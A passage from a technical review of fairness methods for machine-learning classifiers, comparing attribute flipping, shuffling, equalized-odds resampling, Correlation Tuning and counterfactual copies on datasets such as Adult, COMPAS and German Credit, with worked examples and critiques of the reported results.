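| Adult, race | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| German Credit, age | 0.02 | 0.21 | 0.05 |
| COMPAS, race | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.06 |

The gap fell most on the datasets where mirroring changed the scores least. On COMPAS, the two models were almost identical, so averaging them could not have cut the gap by two thirds. The reduction must have come from the rule that favours borderline members of the disadvantaged group. The same is probably true of German Credit. Xiao and colleagues class it as a case for plain averaging, but mirroring changed a typical score by only 0.02, which is within their own 0.05 tolerance for "barely changes", and averaging would move it by only 0.01.

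The borderline rule also makes decisions depend on race. Two defendants with the same record and the same score of 0.48 can get different decisions because only one belongs to the disadvantaged group. MirrorFair can therefore lower the group gap while raising the flip rate, as the adjusted rule did for the ten loan applicants. Xiao and colleagues evaluate only group measures, which would not reveal a higher flip rate.

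Across eight tasks and four types of model, MirrorFair passed the Fairea benchmark in 93% of cases. A version that used the average everywhere passed in 82%, fewer than MAAT's 88%. Reweighing reduced the group gap slightly more than MirrorFair did, by an average of 49% compared with 45%, but MirrorFair did better on measures related to equalized odds.

Mirroring changed scores erratically in random forests and neural networks. With a random forest, one COMPAS defendant's score fell from 0.97 to 0.16. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to the more complex relationships these models can learn. But these models also vary from one training run to the next, so some of the changes may have nothing to do with race. Training two models on the same unflipped data with different random seeds would show how many of the changes come from this variation.

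### Who gains and who loses

A gap between groups can shrink because the disadvantaged group gets more favourable decisions or because the other group gets fewer. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Software Fairness Dilemma*, measured both effects. They applied eight methods, including MirrorFair and reweighing, to 32 combinations of task and model with one protected attribute, which gave 256 comparisons with an unmodified model, each based on 20 runs.

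| Method | Disadvantaged group's favourable rate rose | Advantaged group's favourable rate fell |
|---|---|---|
| MirrorFair | 28 of 32 | 15 of 32 |
| Reweighing | 21 of 32 | 22 of 32 |
| All eight methods | 164 of 256 | 133 of 256 |

These counts include only statistically significant changes. Larger reductions in the group gap tended to come with larger losses for the advantaged group. Chen and colleagues call this a zero-sum pattern and contrast it with earlier findings for images and text, where fairness methods often made results worse for everyone.

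MirrorFair lowered the advantaged group's average favourable rate only from 48.9% to 47.4%, and the overall favourable rate rose by 2.3 percentage points, so "zero-sum" is too strong a description of its effect. The overall rate could rise because none of the tasks limits the number of favourable decisions. A lender with money for exactly 1,000 loans, by contrast, could give more of them to one group only by giving fewer to the other.

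Some of the gains are also doubtful. MirrorFair significantly raised the disadvantaged group's false positive rate in 27 of the 32 combinations. Chen and colleagues treat this as a benefit because a false positive is still a favourable decision, but a loan that a borrower cannot repay may harm her.

They also tried applying MirrorFair only to the disadvantaged group and keeping the original predictions for everyone else. Compared with ordinary MirrorFair, this gave the advantaged group a higher favourable rate in 19 of the 32 combinations, with about the same accuracy. The drawbacks were a significantly larger group gap in 16 combinations and one more favourable decision per 100 people. This version also uses the protected attribute to choose which procedure a person gets, so it is even harder to reconcile with a low flip rate.

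Two protected attributes, such as race and sex, give four groups to compare. MirrorFair raised the least advantaged group's favourable rate in all 12 combinations of task and model, and lowered the most advantaged group's rate in seven. Its effect on the second most advantaged group was inconsistent, as that group's rate rose in four combinations and fell in five.

Chen and colleagues did not test plain flipped copies. How those would affect each group depends largely on the threshold. In the example of eight loan decisions, two more Black applicants get loans under the lenient threshold, and no white applicant loses one. Under the strict threshold, two white applicants lose loans and no additional Black applicant gets one.

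### Flipping race in example rows

Some newer models can classify a person without being trained on the lender's table. A tabular foundation model learns from many other tables in advance, then takes the lender's labelled rows and the new application as input. A language model can do something similar when its user puts the rows in the prompt.

A lender could shuffle or flip race in these example rows, as in a training table. If the model makes the best possible prediction from the examples, the earlier argument still applies, so race no longer affects the prediction but the proxies still do.

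A language model may also have learned associations between race and income or crime from its training text. Balanced examples do not erase those associations, and a few rows in a prompt may not outweigh them. One could test for this by giving the model a set of examples that includes a race-flipped copy of every row, then flipping the race of the new applicant. If the prediction changed, the cause could not be an imbalance in the examples.

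### Adult as a test of the theory

The theory predicts that flipped copies will reduce the group gap about as much as deleting the attribute does, while averaging an original and a mirrored model will work about as well as train then mask. Several studies have tested these methods on the Adult dataset with sex as the protected attribute.

| Method | Study | Gap before | Gap after | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
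| Sex deleted | Ghili and colleagues | 0.170 | 0.163 | 4% |
| Flipped copies | Tayebi and colleagues | 0.186 | 0.164 | 12% |
| Train then mask | Ghili and colleagues | 0.170 | 0.092 | 46% |
| Original and mirrored models averaged | Xiao and colleagues | 0.18 | 0.11 | 39% |

The studies used different data splits, and Tayebi and colleagues used a neural network while the others used support vector machines. The results still fall into the two pairs that the theory predicts.

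Verma and colleagues' finding for the same task does not fit the other results. Deleting the sex column cut their gap from 29 points to 13. Their starting gap is also unusually large, since the gap in Adult's labels is only 20 points. They picked one network out of 240 for each method, and they may have measured the gap on the same reduced test sets as accuracy. Either choice could have distorted the comparison.

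The other exceptions are the German Credit result for flipped copies, which either chance or contrastive training could plausibly explain, and Borca-Tasciuc and colleagues' result for selective copying. None of the later experiments repeated the selective copying test, so the best evidence that copying can weaken proxies is still a single study that did not report how many people its networks accepted.

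## Shuffling designed to equalise outcomes between groups

Shuffling the race entries in the training table leaves proxies for race in place. An altered race column can instead be kept out of the model and used for comparison. *Achieving Equalized Odds by Resampling Sensitive Attributes* (Romano, Bates and Candès, 2020) gives each person a substitute race, chosen so that the model's predictions satisfy equalized odds with respect to it by design. The model is then trained until its predictions have the same relationship to real race as to the substitute.

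### Drawing a substitute race

Each person's substitute comes from the distribution of race among people with the same true outcome. With two groups, Bayes' rule gives the chance of drawing "white":

P(white | Y = y) = P(Y = y | white) × P(white) ÷ P(Y = y)

In the Adult dataset, men make up about two thirds of the people, but about 85% of high earners and 61% of everyone else. With sex as the protected attribute, a high earner's substitute sex is therefore male with probability 0.85 and anyone else's with probability 0.61, whereas a plain shuffle would use 0.67 for everyone. A perfect classifier would predict high income more often for men than for women but still satisfy equalized odds, so it would look unfair against a plain shuffle and fair against the outcome-based substitutes.

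### Why a perfect match gives equalized odds

Write R for real race, R̃ for the substitute, Y for the true outcome and Ŷ for the prediction. The substitute depends only on the outcome, so

P(Ŷ, R̃, Y) = P(Ŷ | Y) × P(R̃ | Y) × P(Y)

P(R̃ | Y) equals P(R | Y) by design. If real race has the same joint distribution with the prediction and the outcome as the substitute does, then

P(Ŷ, R, Y) = P(Ŷ | Y) × P(R | Y) × P(Y)

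Dividing both sides by P(R, Y) gives P(Ŷ | R, Y) = P(Ŷ | Y), which is equalized odds. The argument also works in reverse, so a model that satisfies equalized odds always produces a match.

Among the ten loan applicants in the first section, half of the repayers and half of the defaulters are white, so each substitute race is a coin toss. The postcode rule gives these counts:

| Outcome and decision | Really white | Really Black | Average for each substitute race |
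|---|---|---|---|
| Repays, loan | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Repays, refusal | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Defaults, loan | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Defaults, refusal | 1 | 2 | 1.5 |

The real counts differ from the substitute counts in every row. Under the adjusted rule, they would match in every row, even though changing race changes four of the ten decisions under that rule. Matching counts therefore do not show that a model ignores race.

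### The loss and the adversary

The training loss has two parts:

loss = (1 − λ) × prediction error + λ × D

D measures how much the real combinations of prediction, race and outcome differ from those with substitute race, and λ sets D's weight relative to accuracy. Romano and colleagues estimate D with an adversary, a second network that takes one combination at a time and classifies its race entry as real or substitute. The best possible adversary would be right 65% of the time under the postcode rule and 50% of the time under the adjusted rule.

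Each round of training has three steps:

1. Draw a new substitute race for every training row.
2. Train the adversary to tell real entries from substitutes.
3. Train the main model to predict outcomes well and to make the adversary fail.

Training two networks against each other can be unstable, so the method adds a simpler penalty, which is the squared difference between the predictions' covariance with real race and their covariance with substitute race.

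### Testing a finished model

Substitute races can also test any finished model for violations of equalized odds:

1. Split the test data in two. On the first part, train a helper model to guess the finished model's predictions from race and true outcome.
2. On the second part, measure the helper's average squared error with real race.
3. Replace real race with substitutes and measure the error again. Repeat this many times.
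4. Add 1 to the number of substitute errors that are no larger than the real one, and divide by the number of draws plus 1. The result is the p-value.

If race reveals something about the predictions beyond what the outcome reveals, the helper does better with real race than with nearly all the substitutes, and the p-value is small. (The 2020 preprint prints the inequality the other way round, which would give unfair models large p-values.)

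DiCiccio and colleagues' test shuffles group membership in a similar way, but the two tests can check for different things. Romano and colleagues point out that drawing race without regard to the outcome would test for demographic parity instead. They also warn that their test can miss violations, so a large p-value does not show that a model is fair.

### What equalized odds cost in the experiments

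One simulation shows how much the loss of accuracy depends on whether the model may use race. The outcome is 2X₁ + X₂ for the majority (90% of people) and X₁ + 2X₂ for the minority, plus noise with a standard deviation of 1. The two features have the same distribution in both groups, so a model cannot infer group membership from them. The errors below are root mean squared errors, and even an ideal model would have an error of about 1.

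| Model | Majority error | Minority error | Overall error | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without race, ordinary | 1.020 | 1.659 | 1.098 | 0.001 |
| Without race, with the penalty | 1.303 | 1.240 | 1.297 | 0.629 |
| With race, ordinary | 1.007 | 1.175 | 1.025 | 0.001 |
| With race, with the penalty | 1.061 | 1.053 | 1.061 | 0.402 |

The penalty raised the overall error by 18% when the model did not have race as an input, and the increase fell on the majority. When race was included, the error rose by only 3.5%, because the model could learn a separate formula for each group. But a model with two formulas gives different predictions to people who differ only in race, which shuffling and flipped copies are meant to prevent.

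Romano and colleagues also used three real datasets: a medical survey of 15,656 people, crime figures for 1,994 US communities and 12,958 nursery school applications. The protected attribute was race in the first two and financial standing in the third. In the medical and crime data, the penalty made predictions slightly less accurate and mostly removed the violations the test had detected. The penalty reduced accuracy much more in the nursery data. Two earlier methods gave similar or slightly worse results. All the methods may look somewhat better than they are, because the researchers tuned the settings on the full datasets, including rows they later used for testing.

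None of these tasks has a yes-or-no label. The evidence for Adult and COMPAS comes from a later paper that compares this method, under the name Fair Dummies Learning, with a new one.

### FairICP: several attributes at once

A model can be fair by race and by sex separately but unfair to people with a particular combination of the two. For example, if it favours white women and Black men, the advantages can cancel out in both comparisons. *FairICP* (Lai and Guan, 2025) therefore applies equalized odds to all the protected attributes together.

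The substitutes then have to preserve the relationships between the attributes, which is difficult when the outcome is continuous. Suppose the outcome is a community's crime rate and the attributes are the percentages of its residents who are African American, Hispanic and Asian. Few communities have exactly the same crime rate, so a substitute can't just be drawn from others with the same outcome. Instead, the method has to estimate how all three percentages vary together at every crime rate, and the data needed grows quickly with each added attribute.

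Lai and Guan avoid this with inverse conditional permutation. Like a plain shuffle, it rearranges the real attributes among the rows, and it keeps each person's attributes together as a set. But some rearrangements are likelier than others. If arrangement π gives person i the attributes A_π(i), its probability should be proportional to the product over all people of

P(A_π(i) | Yᵢ) = P(Yᵢ | A_π(i)) × P(A_π(i)) ÷ P(Yᵢ)

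Every arrangement contains the same attributes and the same outcomes, so the product of the P(A) terms is always the same, and so is the product of the P(Y) terms. Both cancel, which leaves

P(π) ∝ ∏ P(Yᵢ | A_π(i))

The method therefore needs only a model that predicts the outcome from the attributes. This is an ordinary prediction task with a single output, however many attributes there are.

For example, suppose 80% of one group and 40% of another repay their loans, and the method considers a person from the first group who repaid and a person from the second who defaulted. Leaving their attributes in place has a weight of 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48, and swapping them has a weight of 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08. The method therefore swaps them with a probability of 0.08 ÷ (0.48 + 0.08), or about 14%, whereas a plain shuffle would swap them half the time.

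The rest of the training follows Romano and colleagues, with an adversary that compares real and rearranged attributes. Lai and Guan prove that a perfect match between the two gives equalized odds as the number of people grows.

In their simulations with up to ten attributes, FairICP did almost as well as a version that was given the true probabilities. Its advantage over Fair Dummies Learning grew with the number of attributes. The next table shows the results on real data, averaged over 100 random splits. The number in brackets is the kernel partial correlation, a measure of how far a model violates equalized odds. It is 0 if equalized odds holds and 1 if, among people with the same outcome, the protected attributes completely determine the prediction.

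| Task | Ordinary model | FairICP | Fair Dummies Learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crime, one racial percentage | 0.340 (0.130) | 0.386 (0.016) | 0.402 (0.023) |
| Crime, three racial percentages | 0.340 (0.259) | 0.418 (0.054) | 0.621 (0.058) |
| Adult | 0.155 (0.042) | 0.159 (0.010) | 0.161 (0.011) |
| COMPAS | 0.336 (0.046) | 0.402 (0.008) | 0.417 (0.008) |

FairICP had its clearest advantage in the crime task with three percentages. At a similar level of fairness, it raised the prediction loss by 23%, compared with 83% for Fair Dummies Learning. On Adult and COMPAS the two methods were close, and an older method designed for categorical attributes did about as well as either.

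When the outcome is yes or no, many people share each outcome, so one can shuffle whole sets of attributes among people with the same outcome without estimating any probabilities. Most lending and criminal justice classifiers predict outcomes of this kind, so they do not need inverse conditional permutation.

The losses for Adult and COMPAS appear to be error rates. If so, enforcing fairness raised the error rate only slightly on Adult but much more on COMPAS, where FairICP raised it from 34% to 40%. Always predicting "no re-arrest" would be wrong about 45% of the time, so the model lost roughly half of its advantage over that rule.

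### Comparing predictions with a plain shuffle

A plain shuffle can also serve as the standard of comparison. In *Fair Supervised Learning with A Simple Random Sampler of Sensitive Attributes*, Sohn, Song and Lin (2023) train an adversary to distinguish real pairs of score and race from pairs in which race comes from a random person. If the adversary can do no better than chance, scores have the same distribution in every group, so demographic parity holds at every threshold.

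To get equalized odds instead, they keep the plain shuffle but also show the adversary the true outcome and weight the shuffled rows by

β = P(race, outcome) ÷ (P(race) × P(outcome))

The weight β is the inverse of the usual reweighing weight, and it makes each combination of race and outcome as common among the shuffled rows as in the real data. With categorical data, β can be calculated from counts. Otherwise, another network estimates it.

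On the Adult dataset, with AUC at 0.85 or higher, the rates of favourable predictions for white and non-white people differed by about 0.1% in relative terms, compared with 7% for the best competing method. But Sohn and colleagues measured the disparity on the validation data after every training step and averaged the five smallest values. The validation data contain only about 1,400 non-white people, so even a perfectly fair model would typically show a difference of a few per cent by chance. The 0.1% figure results from selecting the smallest disparities and is not a realistic forecast for new applicants.

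They also compared their equalized-odds version with Romano and colleagues' approach on the Adult dataset, with both race and age as protected attributes. The relative differences between racial groups, summed over the two outcomes, were 0.047 with their method and 0.358 with Romano and colleagues'. They attribute the gap to the difficulty of training a network to generate realistic combinations of race and age. But the income label has only two values, so they could have drawn each combination from a real person with the same label, without using a network. The comparison therefore shows that a poor generator does harm, but it is little evidence about conditional substitutes in general.

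### Correlation Tuning

Correlation Tuning goes back to changing the race column that the model learns from. Xiao, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness Is Not Just Ethical*, a paper by some of MirrorFair's developers, measure the link between race and label with the phi coefficient, the ordinary correlation between two yes-or-no variables. Write W₁ and W₀ for the numbers of white people with favourable and unfavourable labels, and B₁ and B₀ for the same numbers of Black people. Then

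φ = (W₁B₀ − W₀B₁) ÷ √((W₁ + W₀)(B₁ + B₀)(W₁ + B₁)(W₀ + B₀))

A positive value means that favourable labels are more common among white people. The basic version, CoT-Phi, brings φ to zero:

1. Find the white people with favourable labels.
2. Calculate how many of them to recode: k = (W₁B₀ − W₀B₁) ÷ (W₀ + B₀).
3. Choose k of them at random and change their race to Black, leaving everything else as it was.
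4. Train the model on the result.

In the example of eight loan decisions, φ is 0.5 and k is 2. Recoding two of the three approved white applicants as Black leaves one approval among two white rows and three among six Black rows. The approval rate is then 50% for each race. Applying the same calculation to Adult would mean recoding about 28% of high-earning men as women.

Correlation Tuning resembles selective copying without the original rows, but it has a different effect because it changes the recorded race only of people with favourable labels. Suppose ten white and ten Black applicants have identical features, and the lender approved half of each group. Recoding two of the approved white applicants as Black changes the approval rates to three in eight for white applicants and seven in twelve for Black applicants. With a threshold of 0.5, a model trained on these rows would approve the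 Black applicants and refuse the white ones. Correlation Tuning can therefore teach a model to use race to offset the effect of proxies, as the adjusted rule does.

A second version, CoT-Opt, deliberately uses this. It searches for the share of people to recode that gives the best total of two performance measures and three disparity measures, even if that leaves φ nonzero. The disparity measures are the group gap, the difference in true positive rates, and the average of the differences in true and false positive rates.

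Xiao and colleagues tested both versions on ten tasks using six types of model, with 20 runs of each. The table gives the average reduction in each disparity.

| Method | Group gap | True positive rates | Average of true and false positive rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoT-Phi | 57% | 41% | 55% |
| CoT-Opt | 47% | 51% | 58% |
| MirrorFair | 51% | 42% | 52% |

With logistic regression on Adult, CoT-Opt cut the group gap between men and women from 0.17 to 0.06 and raised the true positive rate for women from 0.18 to 0.36. Accuracy fell by about one percentage point. The gap shrank more than with train then mask, which suggests that the model was favouring women over men with the same features. As in the MirrorFair study, the researchers did not measure the flip rate.

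Under both versions, recoding sex or race changed the group gap for the untargeted attribute by less than 1% on average. Fair-SMOTE, which generates synthetic people, nearly doubled that gap. CoT-Phi added no noticeable computing time.

### Accuracy and the use of race

| Method | What it tries to equalise | Needs race for each prediction | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair Dummies Learning | Predictions among people with the same outcome | No | COMPAS error rises from 34% to 42% |
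| FairICP | The same, for several attributes together | No | COMPAS error rises from 34% to 40% |
| Random sampler | Scores, either overall or within each outcome | No | AUC of at least 0.85 on Adult |
| Correlation Tuning | Favourable label rates in the training data | Yes | COMPAS error rises from 32% to 33% |

The figure for Correlation Tuning comes from a neural network with race as the protected attribute. It lost less accuracy partly because its task was easier, since Lai and Guan protected several attributes at once, and the tuned network still had a group gap of 0.06. But the simulation with separate formulas for each group suggests that narrowing a disparity also reduces accuracy less when the model can take race into account, and only Correlation Tuning relies on this. A lender that must not treat applicants differently by race may have to accept the larger loss of accuracy.

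### Dependence on the labels

Equalized odds treats the recorded outcome as the truth, so a substitute race drawn using that outcome carries over any bias in the labels. If a model copied the eight loan decisions exactly, including the lender's double standard, its predictions would fit the substitute races as well as the real ones. Neither Fair Dummies Learning nor FairICP would correct that model, whereas plain shuffling would remove the double standard.

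The demographic parity version of the random sampler defines fairness without using the labels, though the model still learns to predict them. Correlation Tuning is designed to remove every difference in label rates between groups. That helps if the lender wrongly refused Black applicants, but if the labels correctly record who repaid, it teaches the model a false relationship between race and repayment.

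## Copies that also change the features tied to race

Every method described so far leaves features other than race unchanged. A causal copy changes race and also the features thought to depend on it, such as income or neighbourhood. If discrimination has lowered a Black applicant's income, his causal copy is white and has the income he would have had without that discrimination. Making this copy requires a theory of how race affects each feature, and most of the difficulties come from that theory.

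### Counterfactual fairness

Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, proposed the standard that causal copies are meant to meet. A prediction is counterfactually fair if it would have been the same had the person belonged to another group. Write A for the protected attribute, X for the other features and U for traits that nobody has recorded and that race does not affect. Then for every group a′,

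P(Ŷ_{A←a}(U) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ_{A←a′}(U) = y | X = x, A = a)

Both sides concern the same person, someone in group a with features x. On the right, race has the value a′, and everything that depends on race changes with it.

Calculating the right-hand side takes three steps. The earlier numerical example, where X = 2A + u and Y = X + 2A, shows them for a person in group 1 with X = 3:

1. Infer the person's unobserved traits from the record. Here u = 3 − 2 = 1.
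2. Change race, so that A = 0.
3. Recompute what depends on race. X becomes 0 + 1 = 1.

The causal copy therefore has A = 0 and X = 1, whereas a flipped copy would have A = 0 and X = 3. In real data, the first step usually gives a range of plausible values for u, so the definition uses probabilities.

### Training on causal copies

If everyone in the example gets a causal copy that keeps the original label, each value of u appears equally often with both races and with the same labels, so race by itself no longer helps to predict the label. But among people with the same u, X is still 2 higher in group 1 than in group 0.

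A model that has race as an input can correct for this. Its best prediction is X − 2A + 2, which equals u + 2. Race cancels out, and the group difference in mean score is 0.

A model that doesn't use race as an input cannot distinguish a high X due to race from a high X due to u. In the enlarged table, X has a variance of 2 and a covariance of 1 with the label, so the weight on X is 1/2 and the groups' scores differ by 1.

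| Training method | Prediction | Group difference in mean score | Change in score from group 0 to group 1, X unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original data, race as an input | X + 2A | 4 | +2 |
| Flipped copies | 0.5 + 1.5X | 3 | 0 |
| Train then mask | X + 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Causal copies, race withheld | 1.5 + 0.5X | 1 | 0 |
| Causal copies, race as an input | X − 2A + 2 | 0 | −2 |

When race is withheld, the remaining difference is 2(1 − r²), where r² is the squared correlation between race and X. It is 0.2 if r² is 0.9 and 1.8 if r² is 0.1. With flipped copies, the difference instead grows as r² rises, because a stronger proxy restores more of the racial bonus. After causal copying, the model gives little weight to a feature that mostly reveals race, because that feature does little to predict the label.

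Only the model in the last row of the table satisfies counterfactual fairness, and it does so by using race explicitly. It gives two applicants with the same X scores that differ by 2 if their races differ, because the applicant from group 0 reached that X without the advantage and so must have a higher u. The model would still fail the strict test for explicit discrimination, and a lender's lawyers might well call it disparate treatment. Kusner and colleagues accept that counterfactually fair predictions can differ between people with the same features and different races. Their standard compares a person with who they would be if they belonged to another group, and that counterfactual person would usually have different features.

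They also give an example from car insurance in which leaving race out creates the unfairness. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and prefer red cars. People of one race also prefer red cars but drive no more aggressively than anyone else. Let A be race (0 or 1, with groups of equal size) and U be aggressiveness, with a variance of 1. The preference for red is X = A + U, and the accident rate is Y = U. A model without race gives X a weight of 0.8, so it predicts an accident rate 0.8 higher on average for the group that prefers red cars, although both groups have the same average rate. A model with race learns X − A, which equals U, and so predicts the accident rate correctly for both groups.

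The result in the last row of the table does not depend on linearity. Suppose copying pairs up combinations of race and features, so that copying a copy gives back the original. After copying, the rows with one combination consist of the original rows for people who have it and copies of people with the partner combination. The rows with the partner combination come from the same people. Both sets therefore have the same average label, so the best predictor gives a person and their copy the same score.

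### Predicting from unobserved traits

Kusner and colleagues infer U and train a model on U and any features that race does not affect, without adding copies to the training data. In the numerical example, this gives the same u + 2.

They describe three ways to do it, each needing stronger assumptions than the last. The first uses only features that race does not affect, but there may be none. The second assumes that an unobserved trait, such as knowledge, affects several recorded features. The third predicts each feature from race and keeps the difference between the actual and predicted values. For example, if the predicted value of feature X is 2A, where A is race, it keeps u = X − 2A.

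They tested the last two methods on a survey of 21,790 students at 163 US law schools, predicting first-year grades from race, sex, law school entrance exam (LSAT) scores and earlier grades. They believed that race and sex affected all the recorded scores, so the mildest method had no features to use.

| Model | Prediction error (root mean squared) |
|---|---|
| All features | 0.873 |
| Race and sex deleted | 0.894 |
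| Inferred knowledge | 0.929 |
| Leftover parts of the two scores | 0.918 |

The fair models' errors were 5% to 6% larger than the full model's. Kusner and colleagues then used their causal model to generate students with a different race and compared predictions. Changing race shifted the full model's predictions and, to a lesser extent, those of the model without race and sex. But the comparison assumed that the causal model was true, so it is not evidence that the causal model describes real students.

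### Copies from a stated causal graph

The most direct way to make a causal copy is to draw a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effects, and estimate an equation for each arrow. The R package fairadapt, by Drago Plečko, Nicolas Bennett and Nicolai Meinshausen, takes a graph from the user and adjusts the features in causal order, keeping each person's rank. For example, someone whose income is at the 84th percentile for people of his race and education gets the 84th-percentile income for people of the other race with his adjusted education.

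If u follows a bell curve in the numerical example, X = 3 is at the 84th percentile of group 1. The 84th percentile of group 0 is X = 1, so the copy has X = 1, as before. Fairadapt makes the same kind of change to the features, but it moves everyone to one reference group instead of adding copies. Users can exempt a feature whose link with race seems acceptable, such as the choice of department in the Berkeley admissions case.

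### Copies from matching the groups

Black, Yeom and Fredrikson (2019) built *FlipTest* to audit finished models, but it also produces something close to a causal copy without using a causal graph. It uses optimal transport, which pairs the members of two groups so that the total distance between partners is as small as possible. A woman is then paired with a man whose place among men is similar to hers among women. In the numerical example, the best pairing moves everyone in group 1 down by 2, so it also turns X = 3 into X = 1.

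Exact pairings change a lot from sample to sample, so Black and colleagues train a neural network to approximate them. The approximation adds its own errors. When they mapped one sample to another from the same population, which should change no decisions, about 3% of decisions changed in each direction. They had deliberately made the classifier erratic for this test, so these figures are probably high.

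An audit counts the people whose decision differs from their partner's. Black and colleagues tested this by using Chicago arrest data to build a model of who is likely to be involved in a shooting, and deliberately made it rely too heavily on drug arrests. Of 3,683 Black people whom the model marked as high risk, 1,290 had a white partner marked as low risk. The opposite change occurred for only four people. Drug arrests differed most between these people and their partners, so the audit correctly identified the planted bias.

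In another test, Black and colleagues trained a hiring model on artificial data, using an earlier method designed to make hiring rates similar for men and women. The model hired 30% of women and 27% of men. But among 10,000 women, it rejected 715 whose male counterparts it hired and hired 1,215 whose male counterparts it rejected. It had made the rates similar partly by favouring applicants with long hair.

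Black and colleagues used the law school data to compare optimal transport with causal copies. They trained a model to predict which students would finish in the top half of the class, then gave Black applicants white counterparts made by each method. Counterparts made with Kusner and colleagues' causal graph changed 811 predictions from the bottom half to the top half, and those made by optimal transport changed 835. Neither method changed any predictions in the other direction.

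The similar totals are encouraging but do not show that the two methods changed the same people's predictions. The model also used race directly and favoured white applicants, and both methods change race, so they would agree to some extent no matter how they altered the exam scores.

Optimal transport also removes every difference between the groups, whatever its source. If Black applicants in some city were younger on average only because of recent migration, their white counterparts would be older, even though being white does not make a person older. Black and colleagues therefore treat a changed decision as a reason to investigate further, and do not claim that race caused it.

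### Copies from autoencoders

*DualFair* (Han, Lee and colleagues, 2023) makes copies with an autoencoder, a pair of neural networks in which the first compresses a row of data into a short list of numbers and the second rebuilds the row from that list. During training, a third network learns to predict the protected attribute from the list, and the first network learns to produce lists that prevent this. The list then serves as u. To make a copy, the second network rebuilds the row from a person's list and the opposite value of the protected attribute. The training loss is also lower when copying a row twice returns the original, which is the property that the general argument above requires.

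DualFair uses the copies for contrastive training, but one of its baselines, a logistic regression trained on the original rows plus the generated ones, is a direct test of causal copies. The protected attribute in this table is sex. "Change between copies" is the average difference between the prediction for a person and the prediction for that person's copy.

| Dataset | AUC, original data | AUC, copies added | Group gap, original data | Group gap, copies added | Change between copies, original data | Change between copies, copies added |
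|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.906 | 0.902 | 0.193 | 0.161 | 0.081 | 0.057 |
| German Credit | 0.758 | 0.725 | 0.065 | 0.016 | 0.177 | 0.142 |
| COMPAS | 0.735 | 0.732 | 0.118 | 0.044 | 0.087 | 0.029 |
| Law school | 0.852 | 0.851 | 0.046 | 0.062 | 0.049 | 0.033 |

The only such test with race as the protected attribute used crime rates in 1,994 US communities. Adding copies reduced the group gap from 0.215 to 0.164 and the change between copies from 0.156 to 0.085. It also slightly reduced the prediction error.

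The generated copies moved the predictions in the right direction, but much less than the theory allows. On Adult, the group gap fell by 17%, only slightly more than the 12% that Tayebi and colleagues found with plain flipped copies. The generated copies may have changed too little. A logistic regression may also be too simple to undo the effect of sex on every feature, and the autoencoder may not reconstruct each person's record exactly.

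Han and colleagues conclude that adding copies is insufficient and that DualFair does better. Their results support this for the group gap, which DualFair cut to 0.029 on Adult. But the plain regression with copies had a smaller change between copies than DualFair on all four datasets in the table, and a much higher AUC on Adult (0.90 against 0.80). For someone who mainly wants counterfactual fairness, the simpler method looks better on these results.

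### TabChange: rewriting features only when necessary

An autoencoder may change features that have nothing to do with race. To prevent this, *TabChange* (Dahal, Kacker and two co-authors, 2026) first measures the mutual information between the protected attribute and each other column. Mutual information is how much knowing one column reduces uncertainty about another, and it is 0 for unrelated columns. If it is 0.1 or less for every column, TabChange changes only the protected attribute. Otherwise, it trains an autoencoder with an adversary, much as DualFair does, and uses it to rewrite the row.

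Race's strongest link is with native country on Adult, at 0.1, and with age on COMPAS, at 0.02. Neither exceeds the threshold, so TabChange's copies for race on these datasets are ordinary flipped copies.

Dahal and Kacker judge a copy by whether it is natural, meaning that it breaks none of the regular patterns found in the real data, and by how close it is to the original. They count a copy as valid if it is natural and no competing method made a closer natural copy. The main competitor in this table is an autoencoder without the adversary.

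| Dataset and attribute | TabChange's method | Natural, TabChange | Natural, autoencoder | Valid, TabChange | Valid, autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, race | Flip only | 100% | 99.9% | 100% | 0.7% |
| COMPAS, race | Flip only | 100% | 99.7% | 100% | 12.2% |
| German Credit, sex | Flip only | 45% | 85% | 45% | 37.5% |
| Adult, sex | Rewrite | 99.8% | 100% | 63.9% | 32.8% |
| Synthetic data, race | Rewrite | 98.4% | 99.6% | 26.8% | 49.5% |
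| US health coverage, sex | Rewrite | 99.1% | 99.9% | 1.5% | 97.4% |

TabChange had the highest share of valid copies in 8 of 11 tests. In five of those eight, it flipped only the attribute, which is the smallest possible change and so is almost guaranteed to score best on closeness. In the six tests where it changed other features too, it had the highest share in three.

The German Credit result also casts doubt on the threshold. No single column in that dataset is strongly related to sex, yet more than half of the flipped copies broke a pattern in the data. Many columns that are each weakly related to sex can be strongly related to it in combination, and measuring them one at a time misses this. The fixed value of 0.1 is questionable too. If race on Adult has two categories, white and non-white, the highest possible score on this scale is only about 0.4, because most people are white. Native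 country alone then accounts for roughly a quarter of that maximum.

These tests measure the quality of the copies. Dahal and Kacker did not train classifiers on the copies, so the results do not show whether TabChange makes predictions fairer. For race on Adult and COMPAS, the theory of flipped copies implies that TabChange would leave the proxies in place.

### A transformer that ignores the protected column

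*Efficient and Interpretable Transformer for Counterfactual Fairness* (Dong and Quan, 2026) uses the same term for a weaker standard, which requires the prediction to stay the same when only the protected attribute changes. This is the strict form of the flip rate, and an unaware model satisfies it automatically.

A transformer is a neural network that uses attention weights, which determine how much each input draws on the others. Dong and Quan simplify the network so that information about the protected attribute can reach the prediction only through these weights. During training, they substitute every possible value of the attribute and penalise any change in the weights connected to the attribute.

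On the Adult test data, the penalty reduced the network's measured dependence on the protected attribute from 0.101 to 0.0001. Proxies for the attribute remained, however, and the group gap rose from 0.177 to 0.190. AUC fell from 0.913 to 0.899.

In their main tests, the protected attribute was the customer's age for bank fraud detection and a business's credit score for insurance. The fraud test included a network trained without the age column. Its test AUC was 0.883, compared with 0.891 for the penalised network, and its largest gap between age groups on the training data was 0.077, compared with 0.046. The penalty may therefore have some advantage over deleting the column. But only about 1% of cases were fraud, so a small shift in how many people the network flags could produce much of the difference in gaps.

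### FairPFN: learning from invented societies

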